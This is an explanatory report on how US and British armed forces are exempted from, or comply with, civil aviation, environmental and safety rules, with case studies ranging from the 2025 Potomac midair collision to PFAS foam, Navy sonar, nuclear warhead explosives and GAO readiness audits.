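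The services sometimes use the civil system anyway. The Air Force had Boeing obtain FAA certificates for the KC-46 tanker, which is based on the 767 airliner. A fighter would be harder to certify because the civil standards were not written for aircraft that carry bombs and ejection seats.

### Noise, exhaust and the neighbors of air bases

The FAA enforces its noise limits by refusing to certify designs that are too loud. Military aircraft don't need a certificate, so the limits don't apply to them. The EPA's exhaust standards for aircraft engines also exclude military aircraft, and other EPA rules exclude the engines of some military ground vehicles.

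A noise limit would probably make fighters less capable. An airliner's engine is fairly quiet because it moves a large mass of air slowly. A fighter's engine has to be narrow and expel its exhaust fast to reach supersonic speed, and fast exhaust is loud.

The Clean Air Act also bars states from setting their own exhaust limits for aircraft. But in 1980 a federal appeals court let California regulate smoke from the Navy's engine test cells, buildings where mechanics run engines removed from aircraft. The Navy could clean the smoke at the building without altering the engine, so the state's rule imposed only a compliance cost.

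People who live near bases have had more success getting money than stopping flights. During the Second World War, bombers using an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina, passed 67 feet above Thomas Causby's house. About 150 of his chickens died after flying into the walls in fright. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court held that flights so low and frequent took part of his property, so the government owed him compensation.

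Later rulings limited that right. In 1962 an appeals court rejected claims from residents near an Air Force base in Kansas, whose houses shook from the noise, because the jets did not pass directly overhead. Ten years later the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina residents who blamed a military sonic boom for damage to their property. It held that people can't recover such losses from the government without showing that someone was at fault. A boom alone doesn't show fault, because even a carefully flown jet can cause one. But in 2007 the government agreed to pay homeowners near the Navy's Oceana base in Virginia about $34 million over the noise of fighters that the Navy had moved there.

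The National Environmental Policy Act has given communities some influence over where the military flies. In 2005 an appeals court agreed that the Navy had not properly studied a planned practice landing field beside a North Carolina wildlife refuge, where jets might have struck wintering geese and swans. The Navy gave up the site in 2008. In 2022 a federal judge found similar faults in the Navy's study of extra jet flights from Whidbey Island in Washington State, but let the flights continue while the Navy redid the work.

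### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, Kansas, collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest air accident in the United States since 2001.

Much of the argument afterwards concerned a radio system called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, altitude and speed every second, and ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows pilots the aircraft around them. Since 2020, aircraft in the busiest airspace have had to carry and use ADS-B Out, but no rule requires ADS-B In.

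FAA rules let military aircraft turn off ADS-B Out on sensitive government missions. Its broadcasts are mostly unencrypted, and anyone can follow them on a flight-tracking app, so they would give away the position of a helicopter on a secret mission. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) traces the military exemption to a 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon, which Congress backed in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019.

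The Army interpreted "sensitive" broadly. The Black Hawk was on a training flight for its pilot's yearly test with night vision goggles. But the unit's procedures also classed training as sensitive if it used the routes or landing sites of real missions, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil aviation accidents. The crew therefore had permission to fly without broadcasting.

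The helicopter's crew seems to have tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, as they headed toward the airport, they switched the transponder to a mode that should have turned on ADS-B Out, although an Army procedure told crews not to change modes in flight. The transponder still sent no ADS-B signal because its settings were wrong, and probably had been since the Army installed it in April 2023. The FAA had no ADS-B data from that helicopter for the previous two years. The exemption may have helped hide the fault, since an Army helicopter that wasn't broadcasting would not have looked unusual.

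### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. The airport's controllers could already see the helicopter on radar, and the jet had no ADS-B In equipment to receive the signal.

The board's statement of probable cause first cited the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing airplane. From January 2018 to February 2025, helicopters on this route and a connecting one came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times.

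Controllers had proposed moving the route after a near miss in 2013. One of them recalled hearing that it had to stay for reasons of "continuity of government operations or security," but the NTSB could not obtain any record of the request or the reply. If the controller remembered correctly, a security argument kept the route in place, and that did more to cause the accident than the ADS-B exemption did.

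Several things went wrong that night:

- One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to split the work.
- He told the helicopter that the jet was "circling" to a different runway, but the crew did not receive that word.
- Seventeen seconds before the collision he told them to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment and blocked most of the instruction.
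- The helicopter's instructor said twice that he had the jet in sight, but he was probably looking at another airplane.
- The crew's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, well above the route's limit.

The altimeter error was within the permitted tolerance, and civil altimeters have similar tolerances. But the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how large the combined errors could be. In the year or so before the accident, 49 percent of helicopter flights on that part of the route exceeded its altitude limit at some point. The Army did not know this because it had no program for analyzing its helicopters' flight data. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The NTSB notes that an airline typically employs several people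 full-time on flight safety.

These findings support criticism of the Army's self-regulation, but they also show that a civilian regulator can miss a hazard evident in its own data. The FAA had authority over the route and failed to act.

ADS-B In might have prevented the accident. In an NTSB simulation, a receiver in the jet would have given its crew a first warning 59 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction and distance. Their older collision-avoidance system gave them about 19 seconds' warning, and the alert was only "Traffic, traffic." It could not issue a command to climb, because its designers had turned off such commands near the ground to avoid false alarms. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could show nearby traffic, but they were probably too busy to look at them and could not have heard an alert through their helmets.

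### What Congress has changed

Congress first responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 373 restricts military helicopter training within about 30 miles of Washington. A helicopter on such a flight must send a warning that nearby airliners' collision-avoidance systems can detect. The Black Hawk had done this, so the rule would not have stopped its flight. AIN's *National Defense Act Undermines DC Airspace Safety* (2025) reports that NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy objected that the section did not require ADS-B Out. According to The Washington Times (2025), generals and admirals can waive the warning requirement after a risk assessment if they decide that national security calls for it.

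The Senate then passed a stricter bill, the ROTOR Act. It would repeal the 2018 provision, let the FAA excuse only sensitive government missions from broadcasting, and require ADS-B In. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. Roll Call reports that the military had reservations about the bill's requirements.

The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act. Its section that would require collision-prevention equipment by the end of 2031 covers only "non-military aircraft." The NTSB declined to support the bill as introduced, partly because it did not require ADS-B In on all aircraft that must have ADS-B Out.

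In October 2026 the Army released its own investigation, which weakened the case for a broad exemption. The lead investigator, Lt. Gen. Michael McCurry, recommended using ADS-B Out around Washington and in the country's busiest airspace, and off-the-shelf ADS-B In receivers for all flights over heavily urban areas. The Army says it is carrying out the recommendations.

On November 17, House and Senate negotiators announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that they had not settled the military provisions and that neither chamber had passed the compromise. Senator Maria Cantwell said military aircraft in shared airspace "must meet the same standards as everyone else." Congress will have to start again if it doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January.

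The security argument for an exemption applies only to ADS-B Out. An ADS-B In receiver transmits nothing, so it can't reveal where a helicopter is. Fitting one costs money and takes up cockpit space, but that is mainly a compliance burden, not a security risk. A narrow exemption could let crews stop broadcasting on secret missions and still require them to carry a receiver. Congress has struggled to agree even on this, which suggests that lawmakers do not always separate compliance burdens from security risks when the military objects.

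### Military mishap rates

The services call their worst accidents Class A mishaps, which in recent years has meant accidents that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or did at least $2.5 million in damage. Under self-regulation, the Air Force reduced its major accidents from about 44 per 100,000 flight hours in 1947 to fewer than two in most years since the 1980s.

The Class A mishap rate across the services rose by 55 percent between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, according to Pentagon figures given to Senator Elizabeth Warren. The Army had 15 Class A flight mishaps in 2024, or 1.9 per 100,000 hours, its highest rate since 2007. These accidents are rare enough that a few crashes can change a single year's rate considerably, but a rise across several services over four years is less likely to be due to chance.

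The Army's 2024 rate is at least about ten times that of American airlines, which have roughly 0.1 to 0.2 accidents per 100,000 hours, but the comparison is misleading because the military defines accidents differently and the Army does more dangerous flying. A bird that wrecks a fighter's engine can cause a Class A mishap, but the same damage to one engine of an airliner does not normally count as an accident. Airline crews fly between long runways and avoid bad weather, while Army crews practice flying near the ground in the dark. Army helicopters would still crash more often than airliners even if the Army followed every FAA maintenance rule.

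Public aircraft status can't explain the recent rise in accident rates either, because military aircraft had the same status while those rates were falling. In 2020, a commission Congress had created to study military aviation safety blamed other causes, including too little flying time for pilots, inexperienced maintenance crews and unpredictable budgets. It counted 198 deaths and 157 destroyed aircraft from 2013 to 2018.

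### Nimrod and the British military regulator

Britain also keeps its military aircraft outside civil airworthiness law. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane, based on a 1940s airliner design, caught fire near Kandahar, Afghanistan, minutes after refueling in midair. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people aboard.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and published his review in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refueling and reached a very hot air pipe. Engineers had installed part of the pipework decades earlier, and the RAF had added the refueling equipment in a hurry for the Falklands War in 1982. Nobody had properly considered how dangerous the combination was.

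The Ministry of Defence could have found the danger between 2001 and 2005, when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the Nimrod's safety case, a document meant to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that they are under control. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish." BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. Meanwhile, the ministry was cutting its support budget, and the team that managed the Nimrod's costs was also responsible for its safety.

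Haddon-Cave proposed a separate military regulator rather than putting military aircraft under the civil one, and the government set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes the safety rules for all British military flying, certifies new designs, audits units and contractors, and can withdraw their approvals. Named senior officers, called duty holders, are personally responsible for keeping the risk to life as low as reasonably practicable, and they must halt flying if they can't. Since 2015 the regulator has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, whose head reports to the defence secretary rather than to the commanders who operate the aircraft.

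The British regulator can withhold permission even though it is inside the ministry, while the American nuclear safety board, which is outside the Energy Department, can only give advice. An exempt activity can therefore have a regulator with real power, provided the people who need the aircraft cannot easily overrule it. The NTSB has asked the US Army for a more modest change, a flight-safety organization with its own resources, separate from the office that handles workplace health.

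The British evidence doesn't show how much strong regulation reduces military capability. The RAF retired its last maritime patrol Nimrods in 2010, and the government canceled their replacement the same year, which left Britain without maritime patrol aircraft for about a decade. Ministers said they canceled it mainly because of cost, although the new aircraft also had safety problems. In 2014 the RAF stopped all glider flights for its teenage cadets because of doubts about the gliders' maintenance records, but this did not weaken Britain's defenses.

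It is also hard to tell how many lives the regulator has saved, because Britain has too few serious military crashes to show a clear trend. The regulator's independence is set out in a charter from the defence secretary rather than an act of Parliament, so a later minister could weaken it without a vote.

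## Engines, firefighting foam, sonar and warheads: when a rule would reduce performance

Most of the exemptions described so far spared the armed forces or their suppliers expense, delay or a court case. But obeying a few of the rules would have made a truck, a fire crew, a warship or a warhead perform worse.

### Diesel engines and the fuel they burn

In January 2001 the EPA finalized two rules for heavy trucks. Refiners had to start cutting the sulfur in highway diesel to 15 parts per million in June 2006. Engines built from 2007 on had to meet exhaust limits that in practice required filters and catalysts, which sulfur ruins.

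The US military prefers to run its trucks on jet fuel so that a force in the field needs only one fuel for aircraft and vehicles. The specification for its standard jet fuel, JP-8, allows up to 3,000 parts per million of sulfur, 200 times the new highway limit. *U.S. Army/TACOM LCMC Path Forward for Heavy Duty Diesel Vehicles/Engines* (Schihl, Khabra and Villahermosa, 2005), a briefing on the Army's plans, reported that fuel samples from Iraq in 2004 and early 2005 averaged 878 parts per million of sulfur.

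Commercial engines built to the new standards would also have been harder to fit into military trucks. Many of them cool part of their exhaust and feed it back into the cylinders to produce less nitrogen oxide. Schihl and colleagues estimated that this increases the cooling a heavy engine needs by about 30 percent, and that later standards would raise the heat it gives off to about 50 percent above that of 1998 engines. The devices that clean the exhaust would take up at least five times the volume swept by the engine's pistons. Trucks would burn more fuel, and sulfur in the recirculated exhaust could form acid that wears out the engine.

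These were forecasts by an organization that wanted an exemption, not measurements from trucks in service. But the EPA accepted the most serious one, that high-sulfur fuel could make engines with the new devices fail and permanently destroy the emission controls.

Tanks and other combat vehicles were already automatically exempt. On August 23, 2005, the EPA exempted the military's whole "tactical fleet" from the 2007 exhaust standards. The exemption covers Humvees, cargo trucks, tank transporters, and commercial trucks that the services modify to support combat operations or training for them. Ordinary cars, buses and delivery trucks on bases still have to comply.

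In return, the Army promised to use engines that met the older 2004 standard whenever this was technically feasible and the vehicle could still do its job. The briefing suggests this promise was not very restrictive. Where an engine met the 2004 standard by recirculating exhaust, the engineers planned to remove the recirculation system and recalibrate the engine. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking has described military trucks that drive on American roads but meet only the 1999 exhaust limits.

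The Army once had to negotiate relief from the fuel problem, but the EPA has since made that relief mostly permanent in its general rules. An engine is automatically exempt if it would need sulfur-sensitive equipment to comply and is meant for use abroad where ultra-low-sulfur fuel is unavailable, according to the rule text on FindLaw. A companion rule, eCFR's *Exemptions for national security and military use*, exempts the fuel for tactical vehicles. Manufacturers of engines that don't qualify automatically have to apply, and EPA (2020) told them to explain why they need the exemption, attach an endorsement from a defense agency and allow at least 21 business days.

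The sulfur condition at least ties the exemption to a fact that outsiders can check. But the exemption may last a long time, because commercial jet fuel has the same sulfur limit of 3,000 parts per million. As long as the services want one fuel for everything, their trucks will need engines that tolerate sulfur, even if clean diesel is widely sold.

The EPA has made a similar allowance for civilian emergency vehicles. Its *Direct Final Rule for Heavy-Duty Highway Program* lets manufacturers of fire trucks and ambulances seek approval for changes that prevent a fault in the emission controls from cutting engine power. Regulators may therefore make allowances for any vehicle that people's lives depend on. If so, the tactical exemption owes less to the military's special status than it appears to.

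### Firefighting foam

In 1967 a fire on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* off Vietnam killed 134 service members. The Navy then adopted a standard for aqueous film-forming foam, which contains PFAS, a family of chemicals that break down very slowly. All firefighting foams smother burning fuel under a blanket of bubbles. PFAS also makes a thin film spread across the fuel, and the bubbles and film together stay stable for longer. But PFAS from spills and fire training has seeped into groundwater around bases, and the EPA has linked some of these chemicals to cancer, liver damage and harm to fetal development.

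In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered the military to phase out firefighting foam containing PFAS. The act, reproduced by ToxicDocs, barred the Defense Department from buying foam with more than one part per billion of PFAS after October 1, 2023. The department also had to stop using PFAS foam on its bases a year later, though the secretary could postpone that deadline twice, by a year each time. The act exempted use aboard oceangoing ships. Congress set no such deadline for civilian airports, so on land the military faced a stricter federal rule than they did.

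Tests have measured how much performance firefighting foam loses without PFAS. For a study that the Fire Protection Research Foundation published in 2020, Gerard Back and John Farley fought 165 test fires with a PFAS foam and several fluorine-free ones. Crews typically had to apply the fluorine-free foams at 1.5 to 3 times the rate of the PFAS foam to get comparable results. The military later approved newer fluorine-free foams, but Defense Department tests have found that putting out a fire takes more of these than of PFAS foam, too.

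GAO's *Firefighting Foam* (2024) lists further limitations of the approved replacement foams. They can't be stored already mixed with water, as some portable equipment requires. The Navy's specification for them doesn't cover the most extreme temperatures or require them to work with salt water, which may be the only water available to troops in the field. Firefighters also have to learn a different technique to use them, and a base can't mix brands in one system.

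Other burdens were compliance costs. The department estimated that switching to the new foam would cost more than $2.1 billion, and officials told GAO that the foam itself cost 16 to 21 percent more, depending on the container.

How much performance the military would lose depended on where it used the foam. The Air Force decided it could do without foam in most of its aircraft hangars. Its risk assessment found that water sprinklers, combined with other precautions, put people and hangars at no greater risk. The Navy plans to remove foam from most of its hangars too. Base fire trucks could generally use the new product after minor changes. By the end of September 2025, the military had converted 86 percent of its fire trucks and other non-tactical equipment but only about 20 percent of its facilities, according to the Department of War (2026).

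The Army had more trouble with its tactical equipment, such as the firefighting backpacks that soldiers take on deployments. In 2024 it planned to replace the foam only in buildings and non-tactical vehicles while it looked for a substitute that would work in the tactical equipment. Officials told GAO that if they found no substitute by October 2026, the Army would have to stop using that equipment, and that the department might instead ask Congress for exemptions.

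The department used both of its waivers. The second was issued on July 31, 2025, and ran to October 1, 2026. The department said it needed the waiver to keep enough firefighting systems available to protect life. Before it expired, Congress changed the deadline in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The ban on using the foam now starts on October 1, 2026, and the department can extend the deadline to 2027 and then 2028. Four-fifths of its facilities were still unconverted a year before the new date, so it probably needs at least the first extension.

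Congress also relaxed the ban on buying the foam, which may matter more. Under the original law, equipment that depended on PFAS foam would have become useless once existing stocks ran out, even if the secretary waived the ban on use. The House Armed Services Committee's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act* proposed a later purchase deadline and more exemptions for "specific operational needs." The final bill let the Pentagon keep buying the foam years longer than Congress first allowed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Defense Policy Bill Demands PFAS Cleanup Strategy, Transparency* (2025).

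The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, called this "an alarming step backward" in *Congress opens door to more 'forever chemicals' contamination at military bases* (2025). It argued that further use would add to a cleanup backlog it put at $51 billion. The Department of War has finished its first round of inspections at 704 installations and found that 588 of them need a fuller investigation. Because the department has to pay for the cleanup, it has a financial reason to stop using the foam, but it can also postpone paying. In September 2026 it told Congress that it would again delay its cleanup schedule, this time at 243 installations, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Delays PFAS Cleanup at Over 200 Military Sites*.

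Ships have no deadline for replacing their foam. A ship's crew fights fires with seawater in tight spaces close to fuel and ammunition, and can't wait outside for another fire company. The *Forrestal* fire shows how much harm a shipboard fire might do if the foam worked more slowly. Congress seems to have judged that this danger outweighed the pollution from shipboard foam, which ships discharge into the ocean rather than into drinking-water wells.

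### Sonar and whales

Diesel-electric submarines running on batteries are so quiet that a ship may not detect them by listening alone. The US Navy therefore uses mid-frequency active sonar, which sends out loud pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. The pulses can disturb whales and dolphins or damage their hearing. Beaked whales have stranded and died after some naval exercises, including one in the Bahamas in 2000.

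NRDC and other groups sued over 14 exercises that the Navy planned to conduct off Southern California between February 2007 and January 2009. They argued that the Navy first had to prepare a full environmental impact statement. In January 2008 a federal judge allowed the exercises to continue under six restrictions, including a ban on sonar within 12 nautical miles of the coast.

The Navy challenged only two of the six restrictions. One required it to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Navy already reduced power in steps, starting at 1,000 yards, and shut the sonar off at 200. Because area grows with the square of distance, the judge's limit made the shutdown zone about 120 times as large. The other restriction required the Navy to cut power by 75 percent during "surface ducting," when layers of water at different temperatures carry sound unusually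 far.

The exemptions from the marine-mammal and coastal-zone laws did not end the case, because the groups had also sued under the National Environmental Policy Act. The White House Council on Environmental Quality therefore used emergency powers under that act to approve "alternative arrangements," according to the Congressional Research Service. The lower courts still upheld the restrictions, partly because they doubted that an exercise planned long in advance could be an emergency.

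Nobody had measured how much training the Navy would lose under the two restrictions. Navy officers predicted in sworn statements that losing sonar for a few minutes during a strike group's main encounter with a submarine could spoil the exercise, because the group may take days to maneuver into position. The lower courts expected few interruptions, because ships had rarely sighted marine mammals close by in earlier exercises and surface ducting was also rare.

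In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the lower courts should have given more weight to the officers' judgment. He treated the rarity of surface ducting as a reason against restricting sonar, because crews need to train in those conditions whenever they occur. The Court also held that the groups had to show that irreparable harm was likely, not merely possible. Even if they had, it said, the public interest in realistic training would have outweighed that harm.

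The Navy said 40 years of sonar training in the area had caused no documented injury to a marine mammal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, cited the Navy's own forecast that the exercises would disturb marine mammals about 170,000 times. Both could be true, because most disturbances cause no lasting injury and an injured whale may sink without anyone seeing it.

The Navy had kept training during the lawsuit. In February 2008 an appeals court softened the two disputed limits while the case continued, for example by letting ships keep the sonar on at closer range during critical moments. The Navy held exercises on those terms until the Supreme Court ruled in November, and strike groups still deployed. This suggests the Navy could tolerate some restriction, though it can't show whether crews became worse at finding submarines. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the majority only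 in part, would have kept the softened limits until the Navy finished its environmental study.

The judge's other four restrictions on sonar survived the ruling because the Navy hadn't challenged them. In December 2008, the Navy settled a broader lawsuit by agreeing to follow a schedule for environmental studies of its training ranges and spend $14.75 million on marine mammal research. In 2015, after a judge in Hawaii found that the government had unlawfully approved later training, the Navy agreed to limit or ban sonar and explosives in certain habitats near Hawaii and Southern California through 2018.

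The federal permits that followed kept protected areas of this kind, but let a designated Navy command authorize exceptions for national security. They also kept the 200-yard shutdown distance for the main ship-mounted sonars. The Navy has thus been more willing to avoid particular waters than to interrupt an exercise when a whale passes. Planners can work around a closed area in advance, but a sudden shutdown affects the part of the training that is hardest to repeat.

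### Insensitive high explosive in nuclear warheads

A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which squeezes the plutonium pit until a chain reaction begins. The explosive can go off by accident in a crash or a fire. American designers try to ensure that an accidental blast would almost never cause a nuclear explosion, but it would still scatter plutonium.

Crashes of nuclear-armed American bombers caused radioactive contamination twice in the 1960s. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The explosive in two of its four hydrogen bombs detonated on impact and spread plutonium over farmland and part of the village. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the sea ice. Spain banned American flights carrying nuclear weapons from its airspace, and after Thule the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers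 constantly in the air.

The weapons laboratories had a safer, "insensitive" high explosive based on a compound called TATB. The older explosive can detonate if it strikes something at roughly 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact of about 1,200 miles an hour or more. It is also much less likely to detonate in a fire. But it delivers only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a designer needs about one and a half times the weight of explosive to get the same energy, which makes the warhead heavier and bulkier. This capability penalty follows from the chemistry of the explosive.

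From the late 1970s the United States put insensitive explosive into the B61 and B83 bombs and the W80 cruise missile warhead. Safer explosive matters most in weapons carried by aircraft, because they can be caught in a crash or fire or dropped by accident, and an airplane can usually carry the extra weight. Every American nuclear weapon now carried by aircraft uses it. The Air Force also accepted it in the W87, a warhead for long-range land-based missiles, where weight matters more.

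The Energy and Defense Departments set the rule for these choices themselves. In 1983 they agreed to use insensitive explosive in new weapons unless the design or the military's operational requirements called for the greater energy of the older kind. No outside regulator could check whether a particular weapon met that condition.

The Navy relied on this exception to use the older explosive in the W88, a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. It wanted the missile to carry eight of these powerful warheads over a long range, because a longer range gives a submarine more ocean to hide in. Heavier warheads would have shortened the range or reduced the number each missile could carry. Space was also limited, because the warheads sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage rocket motor.

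In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell (the chair), John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of American nuclear weapons. They found that only about a quarter of the stockpile contained insensitive explosive, and urged that every bomb loaded onto an aircraft have it.

The Drell panel was also worried by the combination of design choices in the Trident II. The Navy had chosen a high-energy propellant that can detonate, where a less energetic one would only burn. If someone dropped or struck a missile while loading it, the motor could explode beside the warheads and set off the explosive in them. That could scatter plutonium around a submarine base, and the panel thought the chance of a nuclear explosion also needed study. It called for a thorough review of the risk and the alternatives, but did not demand that the Navy withdraw the W88.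 It argued that, with the Cold War fading, the country could give safety more weight relative to range and payload.

The government studied a redesign and decided against it. A new warhead and propellant would have been very expensive, and a moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1992 prevented designers from testing a changed warhead. In 2014, when aging parts required work on the W88, officials decided to replace its explosive with new explosive of the same conventional kind. No publicly known accident has detonated the explosive in a W88. That is reassuring, but it can't show whether the risk was worth taking, because the panel was concerned about a rare event with very serious consequences.

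The Air Force gave up some performance to use the safer material in the W87, but the Navy refused to do so in the W88, designed only a few years later. The Navy wanted more range and explosive power, and it could also argue that its warheads spend most of their lives inside a submarine, where nothing like the Palomares crash can happen. Limited exposure to accidents and the value of the lost performance both favored the Navy's choice, so we can't tell from this history which mattered more.

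### The European Union's chemical rules

The European Union has been moving toward a broader exemption for defense. Its main chemicals law, REACH, makes companies register the substances they use and seek permission for some of the most dangerous. It has always let national governments exempt defense, but only "in specific cases for certain substances." In June 2025, as part of a package to speed up rearmament, the European Commission proposed removing those limits so that governments could exempt defense uses more generally.

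Some of these chemicals do affect performance. Chromium compounds, for example, protect aircraft from corrosion, and substitutes don't always last as long. But much of the Commission's case concerned paperwork and delay, which are compliance costs rather than losses in performance. The broader exemption also would not require a government to show that a substitute works less well. The American foam law instead began with a ban on using the foam on land, and Congress then added time where replacements fell short.

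### What separated accepted penalties from waived ones

Better evidence of a performance loss did not lead to more relief. Fire tests had shown that PFAS-free foam was less effective, yet Congress kept its ban on PFAS foam at bases and only moved the date. The loss from the sonar limits was only predicted, but the Supreme Court deferred to the prediction. The loss in the warhead case was well understood, and the government accepted it for most new designs. Relief seems to have depended more on whether the military could work around the loss, when the loss would occur and who would suffer from the hazard.

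The military accepted rules most readily where it could give up some performance. A hangar can have sprinklers in place of foam, and a bomber can carry a somewhat heavier bomb. A submarine missile packed to its limits had no such margin, nor did a truck that had to run on whatever fuel reached the front. In most of these cases, officials could apply a rule in part. They applied it to base fire trucks, ordinary vehicles and particular stretches of ocean, and gave relief for the equipment or the moments closest to combat.

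The military also had more reason to accept reduced performance when the hazard could hurt its own operations. The Air Force lost the use of Spanish airspace for nuclear flights because of the Palomares accident, and contaminated wells leave the Pentagon with a cleanup bill and sick families on its own bases. Diesel exhaust and disturbed whales do little direct harm to the services. This explanation fits the W88 less well, since an explosion at a submarine base would have been a disaster for the Navy itself. The Navy seems to have judged such an accident too unlikely to justify a definite loss of range or warheads.

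These four American cases are too few to establish a general pattern. They are also unusually well documented, partly because somebody sued, asked for a waiver or called in an outside panel. A service that quietly accepts a slightly heavier part or a slower engine leaves no such record, so the armed forces may accept small performance losses more often than these cases suggest. None of the rules would have deprived the United States of a decisive advantage over an enemy. The W88 warhead probably comes closest, and the military refused to accept the performance loss in that case.

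## Audits and statistics on readiness and government compliance

When the Defense Department asked Congress to change six environmental laws in 2002, it argued that many small restrictions on its training ranges were adding up to a threat to readiness. A dispute over one truck engine or one sonar exercise can't settle whether environmental rules weaken the armed forces as a whole. GAO reported on the department's claim in 2002, 2003 and 2008, and each time it found that the department could not show that the restrictions had harmed readiness.

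### How the rules affected training

GAO's *Military Training* (2008) was the last and fullest of these audits. GAO chose to visit 17 training sites because earlier work had found problems there, and the department agreed that the problems remained. The sample should therefore make the rules look more troublesome than they were at an average base.

Some of the training losses were substantial. Officials at the Barry M. Goldwater Range in Arizona canceled 72 of 878 F-16 exercises in 2004 because Sonoran pronghorn, an endangered relative of the antelope, were in the target area. At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, new bald eagle nests caused eight cancellations for Navy special operations units in about three years. Marines at Camp Pendleton in California could use only about 6 percent of the base's 17 miles of sandy beach for large landings, although competing land uses were partly responsible.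 On San Clemente Island, the Navy may not fire illumination rounds during the fire season, usually eight months, so some sailors first get this training after they deploy.

More often, trainers worked around the restriction. Marines at Camp Pendleton planted flags to represent foxholes because digging would have damaged the habitat of a protected shrimp, but planting a flag doesn't teach a Marine how long it takes to dig a foxhole. Vehicles at the Yakima Training Center in Washington State crossed creeks by bridge to protect endangered salmon. At several bases, trainers told units to treat a closed area as a minefield or holy ground, which is somewhat realistic because troops abroad must avoid such places too.

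### What the readiness ratings could detect

GAO then looked for signs of these losses in commanders' ratings of their own units. It reviewed the ratings and written comments for active-duty Army, Navy and Marine combat units from fiscal years 2006 and 2007. Commanders attributed gaps in training to causes such as shortages of people or equipment, but not to environmental restrictions. For the Air Force, GAO relied on officials who said the same was generally true there.

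The ratings were a crude measure of how environmental restrictions affected readiness. Commanders did not have to mention the restrictions, and many left them out if the unit had found another way to complete the task. A unit that planted flags instead of digging foxholes could count the training as done. Some Pentagon officials argued that units could meet every requirement on paper and still be less prepared for combat, though they admitted that this was hard to measure. The two years were also unusual because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were straining the supply of troops and equipment. The audit is good evidence that the restrictions did not leave units unable to meet their training requirements, but it could easily have missed a small loss of skill.

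The services were building better measures, but these also had problems. The Army had a new tool for estimating how much wildlife protection, noise limits and other pressures restricted each base. Officials at several bases complained that it exaggerated the restrictions, and GAO found discrepancies between the tool's data and the land actually available for training at Fort Lewis and Fort Stewart. Neither commanders nor headquarters are neutral sources, since a commander has reason to report that his unit is ready and a headquarters asking Congress for relief has reason to show that its ranges are under pressure.

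GAO also found causes of poor training unrelated to environmental law. In 2005 it reported broken communication systems, impassable tank trails and outdated targets at the ranges it visited, and said the military services had long underfunded their ranges.

### Why GAO found the case for more exemptions weak

The department had requested few case-by-case exemptions and had received all of them. The waiver for the secret site at Groom Lake lapsed in September 2004, and by the time of the audit nobody had renewed it. Opponents of new exemptions pointed out that the department had never used the waiver clauses in the air, hazardous-waste or Superfund laws to protect training.

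By 2008 Congress had relaxed the three wildlife laws, and the department still wanted changes to the other three. GAO asked whether it had made a business case, meaning an argument that sets out the problem, the alternatives, and the expected benefits, costs and risks. The department had described the changes and their possible benefits, but it could not give GAO a single example of these laws hampering training:

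- **Clean Air Act.** The department feared that it could not move aircraft or troops into areas with polluted air. It could not name a case in which the law had prevented this. Before the 2005 round of base closures it had asked the services whether the law would be a problem, and they said it would not.
- **Hazardous-waste law.** The department feared that private lawsuits would stop live firing, but knew of none that had. The Army had restricted firing at Eagle River Flats in Alaska, but it did so on its own initiative in 1991, after linking white phosphorus from its shells to the deaths of waterfowl.
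- **Superfund law.** The department feared orders to clean up ranges still in use. EPA officials said they had never required this unless contamination was spreading off the range.

In its reply, the department agreed that future requests should come with a sound business case but insisted that most of its past requests had one. It said it had explained the risks "to the extent feasible." It also objected to the word "exemptions," because it regarded the changes as clarifications of the law and thought the word implied it was avoiding its responsibilities. GAO did not change its conclusion. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service noted that the department had repeated its request in a July 2007 report, again without showing how the three laws had affected readiness.

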